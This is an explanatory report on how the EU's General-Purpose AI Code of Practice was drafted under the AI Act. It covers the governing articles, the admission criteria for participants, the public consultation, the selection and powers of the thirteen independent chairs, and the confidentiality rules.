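# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Was Drafted

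## What the Code is and what the law says about writing it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose AI model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most capable models.

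Thirteen unpaid independent experts wrote the Code. They were appointed by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, which also organised the drafting process. Nearly a thousand people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the process involved over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops in total. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement co-regulation, in which a law sets general duties and private parties or experts help write the detail under public supervision.

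### The duties that needed detail

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other products. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the usual example. The provider of a model is the company or body that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market. A downstream provider builds someone else's model into its own AI system, as a software firm does when it adds a chatbot to its accounting package.

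Article 53, in the text the Council of the EU issued in 2024, gives every provider four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of its model, including its training and testing, and give this to the authorities on request. It must tell downstream providers enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to meet their own legal duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including detecting and respecting authors' and publishers' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated version of the law as of 27 July 2026, still contains the same list.

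Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, such as serious harm to public health, security or fundamental rights that could spread widely through products built on them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Article 55 also requires providers of such models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the models and the hardware they run on secure.

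These provisions don't specify what engineers have to do in practice. Article 55 requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity without defining "adequate", and requires providers to mitigate systemic risks without specifying how much mitigation is enough. Leaving out the details was reasonable, since the technology is changing so fast that detailed rules would soon be out of date. But the EU's legislators were also in a hurry, having added most of the chapter late in the negotiations.

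Normally the detail would come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. But standards can take years, as the think tank interface notes in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, and the duties on providers were to apply from 2 August 2025. Articles 53 and 55 therefore let providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists.

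### Where the idea of a code came from

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and both of the EU's legislative bodies wanted the law to cover such models, though neither had proposed codes of practice. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems through a later Commission measure. The European Parliament wanted to write requirements for "foundation models" directly into the law and have the AI Office hold a regular dialogue with their developers about compliance and good practice.

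Negotiators added the codes to the AI Act during the trilogue of late 2023, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final wording of a law. Those talks left no public record, so the origin of the idea has to be inferred. The most likely source is a "non-paper", an informal position document, that the French, German and Italian governments circulated that November. According to Euractiv (2023), which saw the paper, the three governments wanted codes of conduct for foundation models in place of prescriptive obligations, an approach they called "mandatory self-regulation". They proposed no sanctions at first, with a sanction regime to follow only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong.

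According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the seemingly contradictory phrase meant that companies could choose whether to sign up, and the rules would bind those that did. The rules were to be fairly light. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* mentions technical data sheets on each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Parliament reacted badly, and one of its officials told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war".

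The trilogue outcome looks like a compromise between the two camps. Parliament got binding duties for providers, backed by fines. The three governments got their codes, but only as one way of meeting those duties, not as a substitute for them. The timing and the idea both fit, so the non-paper is probably linked to the final text, but this is not certain.

### Article 56, step by step

The nine paragraphs of Article 56 set out the rules on codes. Under the first, the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" the drawing-up of codes, taking international approaches into account. The AI Office must therefore get a code started, but the article does not require it to write one.

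Under paragraph 2, a code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. That includes how providers keep their documentation up to date, how detailed the summary of training content should be, which types of systemic risk exist, and how providers should assess and manage those risks in proportion to their severity and probability.

Under paragraph 3, the AI Office "may invite" all providers, along with national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up". Civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders, such as downstream providers and independent experts, "may support the process". One of the main disputes during the drafting was whether the difference between "participate" and "support" justified giving model companies better access than everyone else.

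Under paragraphs 4 and 5, the AI Office and the AI Board should aim for a code with clear objectives, commitments or measures, and, where appropriate, performance indicators. The Board is the body of member state representatives that the Act set up. They should also aim for a code that takes "due account" of the interests of all parties, including the people whom AI affects. "Participants" should then report regularly on how they carry out their commitments. Here "participants" can only mean the companies that have signed, whereas two paragraphs earlier participating meant helping to draft. Using the same vocabulary for both roles added to the confusion when people later argued about who the process was for.

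Under paragraph 6, as it stood during the drafting, the AI Office and the AI Board had to judge whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result, known as the adequacy assessment. The Commission could also approve a code by implementing act, giving it "general validity" across the EU. An implementing act is a binding Commission measure, which in this case a committee of member state representatives has to examine first. It is unclear how these two routes relate. The European Parliament and Council have since replaced the paragraph through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Since 27 July 2026 the Commission has been responsible for the assessment and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The new wording does not mention general validity.

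Under paragraph 7 the AI Office may invite providers to sign, and those without systemic-risk models may limit themselves to the Article 53 part. Paragraph 8 provides for reviews. The last paragraph required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules by implementing act. The Code was ready more than two months after the first deadline and about three weeks before the second.

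Under a definition elsewhere in the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Article 56*, references to the AI Office count as references to the Commission. The same institution therefore facilitated the drafting, helped judge the result, could write a replacement if it found the result inadequate, and enforces the underlying duties against the companies.

### Why a voluntary code matters to companies

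Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind providers whether or not they sign. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a harmonised standard has to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. In practice, the provider must devise and document its own method, then persuade a regulator that already has a text by 13 experts to compare it with.

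The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable and reduces paperwork. It also offered them a year's grace, during which the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and would not accuse it of violating the Act. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine providers began. The Commission has also said that it may count a company's commitments under the Code in its favour when setting a fine, and that companies that have not signed may face more requests for information.

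Unlike following a harmonised standard, signing the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

The Commission insists that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, which is formally right. But somebody has to decide what "adequate" means, and interface observes that the Code shows how the Commission is likely to read the Act's requirements. If so, the wording matters even to a company that never signs, and every provider had a reason to care about who was drafting it. Providers also had a reason to care about the drafting because, if the process had collapsed, the Commission could have imposed binding common rules, and they would have had much less say over the text.

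### What the article leaves out

As a set of instructions for running a drafting process, Article 56 is very thin.

The law does not name an author for the code. The AI Office facilitates the drafting, providers participate, and others support it. Independent experts appear only near the end of the list of those who may support it. The recitals, the non-binding explanations at the front of an EU law, do not name an author either. According to the European Commission's *Recital 116*, the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society, other stakeholders and experts. Thirteen outside experts ended up writing the whole code, which would have been hard to predict from that sentence in early 2024.

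The article also has no rules on admission. The AI Office may invite all providers but does not have to, and for everyone else the article sets no criteria, application procedure or right to a place. It also doesn't say how to settle disagreements. It does not provide for a vote, require consensus or allow an appeal by a group whose comments the drafters reject. The closest provision requires the AI Office and the Board only to "aim to ensure" that due account is taken of all interests.

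Article 56 requires only the adequacy assessment to be published. The drafts, comments, minutes and lists of participants could all have stayed private, and on a literal reading of the article, the finished code could have too.

The EU had some experience to draw on. Online platforms and advertising companies first signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, and a larger group rewrote it in 2022, following guidance from the Commission. Its commitments are divided into measures, and signatories report on those measures. In 2025 it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so it is now a voluntary text under a law with binding duties, much as the AI Code is. The passage in Article 56 of the AI Act about objectives, performance indicators and the interests of all parties also closely follows the Digital Services Act's article on codes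 of conduct.

That made the disinformation code a usable model for the form of the new one. It offered little guidance on who should write the new code, because its signatories had written it themselves. The AI Office's July 2024 *Call for Expression of Interest* to prospective participants cited the Hiroshima Process code of conduct as its example of an international approach. That code is a list of voluntary actions for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The French, German and Italian paper had also relied on the G7 process.

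That call set the working rules. It created a Plenary of all admitted participants, which would meet online and divide into four working groups by theme. The AI Office would pick independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of each group (all 13 are called "the chairs" here). They would turn the consultation responses and comments into successive drafts. Model providers would also meet the chairs in separate workshops. The call covered disagreement in a single sentence, under which the final Code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. That left much to the chairs' judgement. Because these rules were administrative choices, the AI Office could change them during the process without any amendment to the law.

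## How participants were recruited and admitted

The open call of July 2024 replaced an earlier plan that gave AI companies a much larger role. That June, Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission’s rush to build codes of practice* described providers as "in the driver's seat" of the drafting. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?*, a podcast summary, said that a consulting firm would draft the code with heavy involvement from providers, and that civil society groups feared this would amount to self-regulation. On 2 July, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that external consultants would manage the process. These accounts differ on whether the companies or the consultants would draft the code, but none of them assigned the drafting to independent experts.

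A group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs), including Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act, wrote to the Commission because they wanted civil society, academics and other businesses involved. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they complained that the Commission meant to "initially involve only interested providers", which risked letting those companies "define concrete practices on their own terms".

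Given the word "initially", other groups would apparently have joined later, so the dispute was mostly about who would shape the first text. That is still a lot of influence, because later participants have to argue for changes to an existing text. The plan looks lawful, since Article 56 has no rules on admission.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that participation would be based on an open call. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help*, reported this on 11 July and expected the call as early as the following week. The call came on 30 July, and ANSA (2024) described the change as a "turning point". The MEPs' letter probably contributed to the change, since Breton made the promise in reply to it. But if the call was only a week or so away, officials may well have been working on it before the letter arrived. Parts of the earlier plan survived. Providers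 still had separate meetings with the chairs, and consultants supported the process under contract.

### The tests for admission

Applicants had until 25 August to apply, a window of less than four weeks in the middle of the Brussels summer break. They applied through an online form, which experts could also use to volunteer as chairs, and had to submit evidence that they qualified. The AI Office checked their eligibility using that evidence and public information.

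Every organisation had to be listed in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of groups that try to influence its policies. The European AI Office set out the other criteria in its call, which varied by type of applicant.

| Applicant | Required link to the EU | What else the applicant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Existing or planned operations | That it met the Act's definition of a provider |
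| Downstream provider or other industry organisation | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the Code |
| Academic, independent expert or related expert organisation | None | Expertise in at least one working group's topic |
| Civil society, rightsholders' or other stakeholder organisation | An establishment or physical presence | A legitimate interest, and that it represented a wider group |

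A company could qualify without an office in the EU. A provider could do so by offering a model on the EU market, or by having released one elsewhere and taken a genuine step towards entering the EU market, such as moving to appoint a legal representative. A downstream provider could rely on a partnership or commercial agreement in the EU. Civil society and rightsholders' organisations had no such alternatives to an EU office, so an American privacy group without one could not join as a civil society organisation.

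The AI Office reasoned that the Act regulates the EU's internal market, so the Code would affect these organisations only if they were present in the EU. That reasoning applies reasonably well to a consumer group whose members all live in Canada, but less well to a foreign authors' association, because its members' books may be in the training data of models sold in Europe and the Code would cover how providers of those models deal with copyright.

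The category for academics and experts offered a possible way around the rule, because it required no EU presence and also included "related organisations with relevant expertise". A foreign research institute could apply there, and perhaps so could a campaign group with a strong publication record. The call did not define the difference between an expert organisation and a civil society organisation, so the AI Office had some room to decide.

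Providers had to assess themselves against the Act's definition and submit evidence. As a rule of thumb, a general-purpose model had at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data. A model of that size was small by 2024, so the provider category was open to far more companies than the few at the frontier. It was also the most valuable category, because its members were invited to the provider workshops.

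### Whom the rules let in

For example, a computer scientist at a university in Toronto who has published on testing AI models for dangerous abilities would qualify, even if she had never worked in Europe and no European law applied to her research. The Transparency Register would not concern her because she would be applying as an individual, and her papers would show expertise in the subject of the working group on risk assessment. She could join that group or all four, but would speak for herself and not for her university. She could also volunteer to chair a group if she had no conflicting interests.

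A novelist in Lisbon who believes that AI companies have trained models on her books, for example, would not fit any of the categories. She lives in the EU and the Code's copyright rules directly affect her income, but she is not a provider or a downstream provider, and she has no academic expertise in AI or copyright. The remaining category is for organisations that represent a wider group, and she represents only herself. The AI Office encouraged rightsholders in this position to coordinate with an organisation that represented their interests. For her, that would mean asking a writers' association to make her case and relying on it to prioritise her concerns.

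The rules admitted experts with no stake from anywhere in the world, but Europeans who were affected and lacked expertise could take part only through an organisation that represented them. This was reasonable on practical grounds, because the EU has a very large number of authors, many with the same complaint, and an association can present it once, with a lawyer's help. But the AI Office applied the test of representativeness to only one category. Google did not have to show that it spoke for other model developers, and a software firm did not have to show that it spoke for other software firms.

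### The public consultation

The novelist could still answer the public consultation that the AI Office opened on the same day as the call, which did not require admission to the Plenary. The AI Office promised to base the first draft on the answers. For anyone who failed the eligibility tests, this was the main chance to influence the Code directly.

The European AI Office's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) describes a questionnaire in three sections:

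- The first covered the four duties that Article 53 places on every provider.
- The second dealt with models that pose systemic risk. Its topics were the list of risks, how to identify and assess them, technical ways to reduce them, and how companies should organise risk management internally.
- The third asked how to monitor and review the Code once it existed.

Respondents could skip questions outside their field and attach one document. The questionnaire was available only in English, and CEPIC (2024), a trade body for picture agencies, called it an in-depth survey that needed a detailed and technical response. A lawyer at a trade association would have found it much easier to answer than a novelist would.

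The original deadline was 10 September, six weeks after the launch. Kroet, in *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation*, reported that ten trade associations had asked for at least two more weeks, saying the summer recess made it hard to collect their members' views. The signatories included CCIA and AmCham EU, whose members include large American technology companies. The Commission then moved the deadline to 18 September, according to *Joint Industry Request to Extend Deadline for Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024), a notice from EuroISPA, an internet providers' association that had also signed.

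That was eight extra days, a little over half of what the associations had wanted. The AI Office had little room for a longer extension, with the opening meeting due on 30 September and a first draft to follow. The extension helped everyone who answered, not only industry. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, for example, dated its completed questionnaire, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), 18 September. However, the extension did not apply to the Plenary, so anyone who came back from holiday in September was too late to join. The opening meeting admitted only eligible applicants who had signed up by 25 August, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

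The consultation drew 427 submissions, according to the chairs in the European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). CEPIC reported the percentage breakdown that the AI Office presented at the opening meeting. The numbers of submissions below are calculated from those percentages.

| Type of respondent | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32% | 137 |
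| Rightsholders | 25% | 107 |
| Civil society | 16% | 68 |
| Academia | 13% | 56 |
| Not specified | 14% | 60 |

About 250 of the respondents were organisations based in the EU, and at least half represented start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees. Rightsholders sent more submissions than civil society and nearly twice as many as academics, although copyright was only one of eight topics in the first two sections. They probably responded in such numbers because they had a clear financial interest, a specific grievance and associations used to answering consultations. The industry share is harder to interpret, since it combines everyone from model developers to small software firms, which often wanted different things from the Code.

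Some of the early results showed broad support for measures that the AI Office had listed in closed questions. About 90% of respondents, for example, supported data governance as a way to reduce risk, and the same share supported designing models to be reliable, fair and secure. It was easy for respondents to agree that data governance is good, so these percentages give little idea of the harder disagreements over how much of it a company should have to do and who should check.

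CEPIC, a professional lobby group, seems to have confused the consultation with the call for participants. It wrote that the AI Office had invited it to the opening meeting because of its comprehensive response to the consultation, but under the rules its place depended on a separate application. Others may have made the same mistake and answered the consultation believing they were also applying to take part.

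### How many took part, and who they were

The Commission and its critics have published several different totals for participation, and they do not all count the same thing.

The most common figure for the number of participants is nearly 1,000. The Commission first used it for attendance at the opening meeting. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's web page on the process, gives the same number for eligible respondents to the call. The figure therefore seems to refer both to the people who attended and to everyone the AI Office had admitted, although the two groups are unlikely to have been exactly the same.

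The figure of nearly 400 covers only organisations. It comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl. The figure is compatible with the total of nearly 1,000 participants. If that total counts each organisation once, around 600 participants were individuals, and academics and independent experts made up most of the Plenary. If it counts everyone who logged in, the share of individuals was lower, because some organisations will have sent several people.

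By July 2025 the totals had grown. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the press release for the final text, mentions over 1,000 stakeholders, while the Commission's questions and answers on the Code give more than 1,400 participants. The Commission has not explained the difference. The larger number may include people who took part in some other way, such as by answering the consultation. Nearly 1,000 Plenary participants and 427 submissions add up to about 1,400, though that may be a coincidence. If the Commission did reach its total this way, it counted bodies like CEPIC twice. Nearly 1,000 is the safer figure for the size of the Plenary at the start, and 1,400 is best read as a loose total for everyone who contributed at some point.

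Model providers were a small minority. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported list for the provider workshops, which implies a little over 30 providers, or less than a tenth of the organisations. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but the Plenary never voted on the text, and influence depended much more on access to the chairs and on having staff to write comments than on headcount.

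Public bodies did not have to meet the admission criteria. The AI Office invited agencies from around the world that work on the risks of general-purpose models to attend as observers, and member states followed the drafting through the AI Board.

The AI Office has not announced whether it rejected any applicants, and there is no record of a rejected applicant going to court. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest. Nearly 1,000 were admitted, which suggests few rejections, although both figures are rounded. Even if no one was rejected, that would not show that the process was open to all, because people who saw from the call that they were ineligible probably did not apply.

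### The participant list

The AI Office said in the call that it "might" publish the names of participants. The Commission's web page on the process links to a document on the professional organisations that took part, but the individuals were harder to identify.

Parliament had set up a working group, co-chaired by Benifei, to follow how the Commission was implementing the AI Act. According to Bertuzzi (2024), in *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act’s early days*, the MEPs in the group asked for the list of participants at their first meeting with the AI Office, on 24 October 2024.

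Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, who took part in the drafting, also asked for the list of individual participants but did not get it. She told Corporate Europe Observatory that she wrote down every name she saw on screen during meetings and looked the people up afterwards to see whether they might be allies. "If you don't know who is part of the group, you cannot coordinate," she said. Large companies needed the list less because they could find each other through colleagues, trade associations and their own workshops.

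A researcher used the EU's transparency rules to request documents on the drafting. In its reply in February 2026, the Commission indicated that it held one list of participating organisations and another of all participants. Keeping the second list private is defensible, because academics and experts had joined as individuals, and publishing their names would have exposed them to lobbying or to pressure from employers and funders.

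But outsiders also knew least about the individuals who took part. Organisations had to be in the Transparency Register, which publishes who they are and what they lobby for, but individuals did not. The call required candidates for the chair roles to declare their interests, but did not require this of other academics and experts. A professor whose laboratory depended on money from a model provider could therefore join as an independent expert, and without the names, nobody outside the AI Office could check how many such people there were.

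## The independent chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the text

The Commission named the 13 chairs on 30 September 2024, the day of the opening meeting. The public consultation had closed 12 days earlier. The chairs had a little over six weeks to read its 427 submissions and write the first draft, which came out on 14 November. They were unpaid, and most of them had another job.

### The four working groups and their chairs

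The AI Office had divided up the subject in its July call, before it knew who would do the drafting. Working Group 1 took the duties that apply to every provider, mainly documentation and copyright. The other three groups shared the rules for models with systemic risk:

- Working Group 2 dealt with identifying risks, starting from a list that the AI Office would propose, and with assessing them, for example by testing how a model behaves under attack.
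- Working Group 3 dealt with technical ways to reduce the risks, including the security of the model and the hardware it runs on.
- Working Group 4 dealt with how a company manages risk internally, and how it records and reports serious incidents.

The European Commission published a short biography of each chair, with a country next to the name. Most of the affiliations below come from those biographies.

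| Group | Name | Role | Country listed | Main affiliation in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency | Spain | ELLIS Alicante Foundation, Spain |
| 1 | Alexander Peukert | Co-chair, copyright | Germany | Goethe University Frankfurt, Germany |
| 1 | Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency | US | Stanford University, US |
| 1 | Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair, copyright | France | University of Ottawa, Canada |
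| 2 | Matthias Samwald | Chair | Austria | Medical University of Vienna, Austria |
| 2 | Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair | Italy | University of Oxford, UK |
| 2 | Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair | Germany | Independent systems designer |
| 3 | Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Canada | Université de Montréal and Mila, Canada |
| 3 | Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair | Italy and Germany | KIRA Center, Germany |
| 3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair | Canada | University of Cambridge, UK |
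| 4 | Marietje Schaake | Chair | Netherlands | Stanford University, US |
| 4 | Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair | Sweden | Centre for the Governance of AI, UK |
| 4 | Anka Reuel | Vice-chair | Germany | Stanford University, US |

Ten of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs have an EU country next to their name, but eight worked mainly for institutions outside the EU, three of them at Stanford, and only four worked mainly for one inside it. Castets-Renard is a borderline case because, according to the University of Ottawa, she also held a chair at an AI institute in Toulouse. Even without her, more of the group worked mainly outside the EU than inside it.

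Only the two copyright chairs were lawyers. Most of the others had a background in computer science or AI governance, and Schaake had spent ten years as a member of the European Parliament. This mix is slightly odd for a text meant to spell out what a law requires, but a law degree is little help in deciding how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the chairs could get legal advice from Commission officials.

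Several of the people working on systemic risk already had professional ties to each other. Privitera was the lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio chaired, and Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. All three were in Working Group 3. Rajkumar and Zacherl had both helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. These ties probably helped people who had to draft quickly, and none of them is a conflict of interest. But the field was small, so choosing people from many countries did not necessarily bring in people from different professional circles.

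### How the AI Office selected them

The chairs were volunteers. Any academic or independent expert who applied to join the Plenary could ask to be considered as a chair, and the European AI Office made the appointments. The Office listed three criteria in its call. The first was expertise in the subject of at least one working group. The second was the ability to do the job, which candidates could show through experience of moderating large discussions or condensing comments from many groups. The third was availability every week from September to April, with some more intensive periods.

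The third criterion was independence. A chair could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. Candidates had to declare all direct and indirect interests related to the Code and commit to acting in the public interest.

When the Commission announced the names, it also mentioned geographical diversity and gender balance, which were not among the criteria in the call. Five of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs are women. EU bodies normally consider such factors, so the candidates probably expected it, but the call would have been more accurate if it had mentioned them.

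The chairs were unpaid, which made it easier to present them as independent of the Commission but limited who could take the job. The work lasted until July 2025, three months longer than planned, and a freelancer or someone at a small charity would have found it harder to give up that much time than a researcher with a supportive university. This may partly explain why so many of the chairs came from well-known research institutions, although such institutions also employ many of the leading experts.

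The AI Office said in the call that it "might" publish the chairs' declarations of interests and CVs. The biographies are public, but the declarations do not appear to be. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that the AI Office had selected them partly for their independence, "including absence of financial interests". Zacherl's biography, for example, mentions earlier work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. That experience is useful for writing rules on testing models, and a past job is not itself a present interest. But outsiders cannot check the chairs' independence from biographies alone, because these do not show what any of the 13 declared or which interests the AI Office considered disqualifying.

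Publishing the declarations would have had little downside. Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding them than for withholding the list of individual participants, since the chairs had accepted a public role and their names were already known.

### The question from Parliament

In August 2024, before the AI Office appointed the chairs, *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024) called them the "de facto pen holders" and described their selection as one of paramount importance. Kai Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and Cornelia Kutterer worked for a consultancy and advised an AI safety group. They pointed to a precedent in the Code of Practice on Disinformation, where the Commission had pushed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair.

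They also discussed how European the group should be. They argued that the Code should focus on EU values, which called for strong EU representation. But many leading experts on AI safety worked elsewhere, and appointing some of them would make success more likely and help bring non-European companies on board. The AI Office's choices fit this argument well. It may have seen people with European passports who worked at Stanford or Oxford as a good compromise, although it has not explained its choices in those terms.

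Zenner and Kutterer expected the appointments in mid-September, but they came about two weeks later. Breton had resigned as commissioner on 16 September, and *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported on 24 September that a change of leadership at the Commission might have disrupted the process.

Around the same time, Voss and two other members of Parliament, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, sent the Commission a written question asking how it was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could deliver an adequate Code in such a short time. The three came from the centre-right, liberal and green groups. Kroet reports in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that the Commission had not replied by the time it announced the names.

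The later record is sparse. On Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, the page *3 Written questions of Svenja HAHN* lists a question about the appointment of the chairs under 5 December 2024, with no answer shown. The gap between September and December may reflect how Parliament processes questions. Any answer would have come too late to affect the selection, because the chairs were already at work.

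The worry about time was justified. In the third draft, in March, the chairs wrote that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version, and they later missed the legal deadline.

### What the chairs had the power to decide

The call described the chairs' main task as synthesising participants' submissions, moderating discussions and helping to produce good drafts efficiently, but in practice the chairs wrote the Code. All three drafts appeared in their names, and the European Commission published each one as "written by independent experts". This label gave the chairs credit for their work and let the Commission distance itself from any passages that proved unpopular.

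The chairs did not need anyone's agreement to put a rule into a draft, and at times they adopted rules that most participants opposed. The call mentioned reaching consensus, and participants were asked to look for common ground, but no rule in the call stopped the chairs from going ahead without consensus. This is unusual. In a European standards body, the person who leads a working group also prepares drafts, but has to bring the members to a consensus. Under the EU's data protection law, companies or their associations write their own codes of conduct, and they control the text even if they hire a consultant to help.

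Much of the public information about the chairs' working conditions comes from the co-chair for copyright, who helped to write the Code and so isn't a neutral observer. But someone who wanted to make the process look good would probably stress how widely the participants agreed rather than describe these conditions.

The treatment of performance indicators shows how much the chairs could change between drafts. Article 56 provides for such indicators "as appropriate", and the AI Office repeated this in its call. The second draft included them. In the third, the chairs removed them all, tightened the reporting commitments instead, and told participants not to expect any indicators in the final Code. The phrase "as appropriate" was flexible enough to allow this, but it was a significant choice about how to measure whether companies kept their commitments, and participants had no vote on it.

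The chairs also set their own drafting principles. The third draft lists seven, including that measures should be proportionate to the risk and that smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply. Article 56 already calls for proportionate management of systemic risks, but the chairs had to decide what that meant for each measure, and the principles show how they intended to do so.

They also used the drafts to advise the AI Office publicly on questions they had no power to settle, including some outside the Code. The AI Office planned to clarify in its own guidelines what happens when a company modifies a model that someone else built, but the chairs wrote in the third draft that the company's duties should be limited to its modifications. They based their draft on the assumption that only a small number of models would pose systemic risk. In an appendix to the safety section, they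 made recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and updating the Code.

The chairs could not give the Code legal effect, which depended on the AI Office and the AI Board finding it adequate, and they could not make anyone sign it. The Code would have achieved little if the largest providers had refused to sign it, and even less if the Commission had considered it inadequate. The chairs therefore had good reason to find out what the providers and the Commission would accept before they finished the text, and they had regular contact with both.

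That made it easier for them to overrule some participants than others. A writers' association that disliked the copyright rules could complain, but it could not withhold a signature or refuse approval. The chairs were formally just as free to reject a large provider's comments, but in practice doing so carried a much greater risk for the whole project.

### The missing coordinator and the three chapters

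The AI Office had planned for one of the chairs to coordinate the others. This person would have worked closely with the AI Office to combine the four groups' drafts and keep them coherent. Zenner and Kutterer thought this might be a ninth post, in addition to eight chairs and vice-chairs. The AI Office appointed 13 people but, for reasons that are unclear, gave none of them the role.

The groups then became more separate, as the format of the drafts shows. The first draft was a single 36-page document with a common preamble and objectives. The second, in December 2024, was also a single document but ran to 66 pages. The third, in March 2025, was split into four documents. One held the preamble, the objectives and all 18 commitments, and the other three set out the detailed measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

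By then the three parts no longer looked like the work of one team. The transparency section included a form for companies to document their models. The copyright section, by two law professors, was in dense legal prose. The safety section was 61 pages long and had diagrams, a glossary, summaries of changes and material for possible future recitals.

The final Code consists of three chapters with separate authors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website on the AI Act, attributes the Transparency and Copyright chapters to Working Group 1, which in effect had split in two, and the Safety and Security chapter to the other three groups, which had merged their work. Two people were therefore responsible for Transparency, two for Copyright and nine for Safety and Security.

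A coordinator would probably have produced a more uniform text, but the original division into groups also contributed to the unevenness. Working Group 1 combined documentation and copyright, which have little in common, and the exemption for open-source models covers only documentation. The Act treats systemic risk in one article, but the AI Office had divided it among three groups. Those groups had to work together because it is difficult to write about reducing a risk without knowing how someone else has defined and measured it.

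The three chapters fit the Act better than the four groups did. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an outside analysis from March 2025, had proposed a similar split, with separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk mitigation, to simplify the discussions and clarify the rules. The departure from the plan was therefore not necessarily a failure.

However, no one was in charge of the whole text, so nobody had the specific task of checking that the three parts used the same approach or required a similar level of effort. Because the chapters appeared separately, it also became unclear whether the Code was one code or three, which mattered once companies had to decide what to sign.

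### The confidentiality rule

Each chair had to sign a confidentiality declaration that forbids disclosing details of the drafting process until 10 July 2030, five years after the Code's publication, unless the AI Office gives written permission.

Some confidentiality was reasonable during the drafting. Companies may have told the chairs about security measures or unreleased products, and the chairs needed to try out ideas on each other without the press reporting them. Company secrets could also deserve protection for years afterwards. But the declaration covers the drafting process itself, and the reasons for keeping that confidential for five years after the final text is public seem weaker. The AI Office also decides on exceptions, although its own influence on the text is among the things outsiders most want to know.

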